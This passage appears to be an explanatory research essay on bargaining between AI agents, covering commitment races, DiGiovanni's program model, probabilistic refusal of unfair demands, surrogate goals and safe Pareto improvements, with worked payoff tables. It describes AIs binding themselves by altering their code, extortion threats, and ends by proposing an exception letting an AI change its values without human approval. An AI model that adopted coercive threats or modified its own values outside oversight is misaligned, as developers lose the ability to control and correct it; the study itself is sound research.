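One objection is that a capable agent would foresee the disaster and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that both agents would benefit from thinking longer, but each gains by committing sooner, so an earlier, less wise version of the agent may make the commitment. Another objection is that people seldom carry out devastating threats. Kokotajlo answers that an AI could bind itself just by altering its code, might be harder to retaliate against, and might care less about its reputation. He is less sure how to answer a third objection, that an agent foolish enough to rush into commitments would be too foolish to do much harm. He hopes this is true but wouldn't rely on it.

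*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that a superintelligent AI could protect itself by not simulating the other agent until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and then claimed only that the method might stop a small overlap between demands from escalating. Waiting to simulate the other agent protects an agent from being coerced, but two agents that both wait can still make incompatible demands.

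Better technology for proving commitments or disclosing values would not be enough to prevent incompatible commitments either. Clifton notes that even if everyone's commitments are credible, agents will sometimes have to commit while uncertain what others have committed to.

### DiGiovanni's model of bargaining

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) describes what agents do before they start to bargain. Each agent eventually settles on a program, a procedure that determines what it will demand and what it will do if talks fail. A program might demand everything if it can prove that the other program would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half. Bargaining starts once each agent knows which program the other has committed to. If their demands are compatible, they divide the resource accordingly. If not, each does what its program prescribes for failed talks,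 which may mean fighting.

Until then, an agent can do three things at any moment. It can commit to part of its program, for example by ruling out any share below 50 percent or by delegating later decisions to a particular kind of successor. It can open or close a channel for learning about the other agent's commitments. Or it can prepare, by thinking longer or by developing better ways to commit.

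Partial commitments let an agent protect itself early without fixing everything while it knows little. Two agents that each refuse any share below half can still agree on an even split, but if each refuses any share below 60 percent, they can't agree.

An agent that isn't ready to commit can protect itself by closing the channel through which it would learn of another agent's commitments. Suppose A wants to adopt a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that it has done so. B could use the delay to commit to a high demand, but this benefits B only if A will learn of it and adapt. If A visibly closes its channel, B has less reason to do this. But B may also close its own channel, and then neither can adapt to the other.

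DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents reach an equilibrium. Each may act sensibly on its beliefs about the other's program, but those beliefs may be wrong, as they were when both drivers toughened. The model also drops the assumptions that agents commit simultaneously, maximise expected utility or can read each other's source code.

It assumes that the agents have no private information and make only fully credible commitments. DiGiovanni expects both assumptions to fail in practice, but doesn't expect this to change the main conclusions about the most promising remedies, such as safe Pareto improvements. The second expectation is a judgement rather than a result, and is worth checking for each remedy.

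### Sometimes refusing an unfair offer

Suppose B thinks an even split is fair, and A demands 0.7. Always accepting would give A an incentive to make unfair demands, while always refusing would mean that even sincere disagreements about fairness end in conflict. B can instead accept with a probability just below 0.5/0.7 (about 0.71). If a refusal would leave A with nothing, A then expects slightly less than 0.5 from demanding 0.7, so it does better to ask for half. Shlomi gives a similar example in an online comment and traces the idea to a post by Yudkowsky.

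In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky proposed accepting a deal you consider unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under the deal you consider fair. Suppose both agents get 8 if negotiations fail, you think (12, 12) is fair, and the other agent thinks (11, 13) is fair. You can accept (10, 11). The other agent gets 11 instead of the 12 you would have given it, so it hasn't gained by being stubborn, and both of you still do better than 8.

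A commenter proposed a less wasteful version, in which each agent gets the share the other thinks it deserves. If A thinks half is fair and B thinks B deserves 0.6, then A gets 0.4, B gets 0.5, and only 0.1 goes to waste. Another participant objected that B would then lose nothing by claiming A deserved even less. A small penalty for unfairness fixes this.

Opaque values make it hard for B to know how often to accept an unfair demand, because the right probability depends on how much A would mind a fight. In the base game, A gets 0.4 from a fight, so B has to accept a demand of 0.7 less than a third of the time to make it unprofitable. If B wrongly thought that a fight would leave A with nothing and accepted 71 percent of the time, A would average 0.61 and keep making unfair demands. If B assumed that A minded fighting very little, B would be safe from exploitation but would fight more often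 over honest disagreements.

Critics of Yudkowsky's proposal also questioned what counts as fair. They pointed out that two agents' utilities have no common scale, so (12, 12) need not be an even split. Yudkowsky replied that he was assuming some notion of fairness and asking how to enforce it. Shlomi adds that when values are opaque, an agent can lie about its utilities to shift the supposedly fair point. Agents could avoid this by defining fairness in processor-hours, though the same number of hours may be worth much more to one of them.

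B can keep its own values hidden, however. Suppose every B, firm or yielding, commits to accept a demand of 0.6 just under half the time and a demand of 0.9 just under a fifth of the time. A then does best to ask for 0.5 whatever it thinks B's type is. They never fight, and A gains nothing by learning B's type. A yielding B would rather accept 0.4 than fight, so it would have to prove that it would stick to this policy before A committed to demanding 0.9. The two would therefore still race to commit first.

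### Layered commitments

Agents can also plan for what to do if their commitments are incompatible. Clifton suggests a hierarchy of bargaining processes, in which agents whose commitments are incompatible at one level bargain again at the next. For example, A and B might agree to scale down their demands in proportion if they add up to more than the whole. If each demands 60 percent, each then gets half.

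The Center on Long-Term Risk raises the objection that an agent known to back down when demands clash invites others to demand more. Under the proportional rule, A could demand 90 percent against B's 60 and get 60 percent of the block instead of half. Expecting this, each agent may prefer a commitment it can't revise.

The rule for resolving a clash between demands must not reward an agent for demanding more. Each agent could agree to a fallback that is better than fighting but gives the other agent no more than that agent would have got by giving in. The agents can see that their demands clash without reading each other's values, but each needs to know which fallbacks the other would prefer to a fight.

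### Surrogate goals

Some clashes will end with an agent carrying out a threat, and a surrogate goal is meant to make such a threat harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post. B designs its successor to dislike something that doesn't matter, such as someone simulating clouds, about as much as losing what B values. An extortionist can then threaten to simulate clouds. If the successor refuses to give in and the extortionist follows through, B loses nothing it originally cared about.

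The extortionist will switch to the surrogate threat only if it works as well as the original one. The Center therefore requires the successor to be equally likely to give in to equally credible threats of either kind, and the surrogate threat to be slightly easier to carry out. The extortionist then prefers the surrogate threat and has almost no reason to change its demand.

Opaque values complicate this. In the extortion example, A had to guess which of two assets B valued at 0.5 and which at 0.1. A guessed correctly 80 percent of the time, so B paid the 0.4 it demanded 80 percent of the time. If B's successor publicly disliked cloud simulations as much as losing the more valuable asset, A would no longer have to guess and would get 0.4 every time. B's average loss would rise from 0.34 to 0.40. To avoid this, the successor would have to give in to cloud threats only 80 percent of the time,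 and B would have to know how accurately A could have guessed its values. B's average loss would then fall slightly, from the original 0.34 to 0.32. The benefit would be much greater if the original threats were catastrophic.

A might also doubt that B's successor really minds clouds. B could offset this risk by choosing a surrogate threat that is noticeably easier to carry out than the original and having its successor respond equally to both. A would have to verify only the new goal, not all of B's values, and this verification may be easier if B builds a simple successor.

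Timing also matters. If B commits to refusing all payments and then adopts the surrogate goal, A has reason to suspect that B set its policy knowing that the threats would be harmless. The Center therefore considers it important to find out whether surrogate goals work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the general idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), for owners who send representatives to play a game for them. The owners trust their representatives but can't say how likely they are to play in any given way. So the owners look for instructions that are certain to improve the result for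 everyone, such as to ignore some strategies or to value outcomes differently.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) extends this to programs that can read each other. In the paper's example, two AI assistants, A and B, each choose one of three meeting slots. Slot 1 gives A's owner a payoff of 3 and B's owner 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives each of them 1. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0.

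Suppose each assistant insists on its owner's favourite slot 75 percent of the time and otherwise chooses the other's favourite, which is an equilibrium. They fail to agree 62.5 percent of the time, and each owner's average payoff is 0.75. Now suppose both use renegotiation programs, which first work out what the original programs would have chosen and switch to slot 3 if those choices differ. Each owner then gets 1 instead of 0 whenever the original programs would have failed to agree, and the other outcomes stay the same, so each owner's average rises to 1.375. The change would help, or at least do no harm, whatever the original probabilities were.

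An assistant may respond to this safety net by insisting more often, because insisting now gives its owner at least 1 and sometimes 3, while yielding always gives 1. If both assistants always insist, they always end up at slot 3 and each owner gets 1, which is still better than 0.75, but most of the gain is lost. The outcome is worse if A's assistant always insists and B's turns out not to renegotiate, because they then fail to meet 75 percent of the time and B's owner averages only 0.25.

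B will therefore want assurance that taking part won't make A more demanding. The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes two versions of this assurance. Under participation independence, A makes the same demand whether or not B takes part. Under foreknowledge independence, A also makes the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that B would refuse. If A demands 60 percent whether or not B takes part, but would have demanded 50 percent had it known B would refuse, it satisfies only participation independence. Researchers disagree about whether the stricter condition is necessary.

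Agents might also insist on different improvements, which would recreate the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on what the other program announces. They prove that, given certain beliefs, each agent will be willing to include in its set outcomes that guarantee each side at least its worst payoff from any efficient deal. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1 each, the same as giving in. Because this fallback gives the other side no more than giving in would, it gives the other side no reason to bargain harder.

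Their proof assumes that agents don't expect others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate. Punishing such an agent would be self-defeating if it meant losing the fallback. But the Center notes that an agent might respond to something cruder, such as whether its counterpart uses safe Pareto improvements at all. It also acknowledges that the published program offers the fallback too freely, which invites exploitation, though making the offer conditional seems to solve this. The proof also assumes that agents commit independently and can check how the other's program would have responded to different programs.

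### When a safe fallback needs a reading

The program game also assumes that everyone knows the payoffs. This assumption matters more than DiGiovanni's reason for leaving out private information implies. The Center describes a fallback in which agents bargain as before but, if bargaining breaks down, honour the result of a simulated war. In the base game, they could toss a fair coin for the block, since each wins half the time. Suppose half of Bs are yielding, so A demands 0.9.

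| After B refuses | A's average payoff | Firm B's payoff | Yielding B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| They fight | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| They toss a coin, and only firm Bs refuse | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| They toss a coin, and every B refuses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If each B answers as it did before, A and the firm Bs gain and the yielding Bs lose nothing. But a yielding B can now get 0.5 by refusing instead of 0.1 by accepting, and A can't tell it from a firm B. Once every B refuses, A is worse off than when refusals led to fights, so A won't agree to the coin toss. Giving B a smaller share of the block doesn't help, because a firm B needs at least 0.4 to prefer the fallback to a fight, and a yielding B will refuse a demand of 0.9 if the fallback gives it more than 0.1.

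If A could read B's type accurately, it could offer the coin toss only to firm Bs, which would solve the problem. The conditional disclosure that DiGiovanni and Clifton proposed would also solve it, if B could prove its type. A fallback that spared only A from damage would leave B's choices unchanged, but it would give A a reason to demand more. With 30 percent of Bs yielding, an A that lost nothing by fighting would demand 0.9 instead of 0.6, and the chance of conflict would rise from zero to 70 percent. To make that fallback safe, A would have to commit to the demand it would have made without the fallback.

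Agents that can't read each other's programs might still use promises that anyone can check by watching what happens. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies improvements that rely on such promises, including disarmament, in which players promise not to take certain actions. B can see whether A has broken such a promise without knowing what A wants. But to know beforehand that the promise will benefit both sides, the agents need some idea of how it will change each side's play, which depends on their values.

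Agents could also lose the option of a safe improvement before they need it. The Center gives the example of developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, in order to keep it under control. If a war between AIs killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could avoid this by allowing an exception for surrogate goals when nobody is left to approve them.
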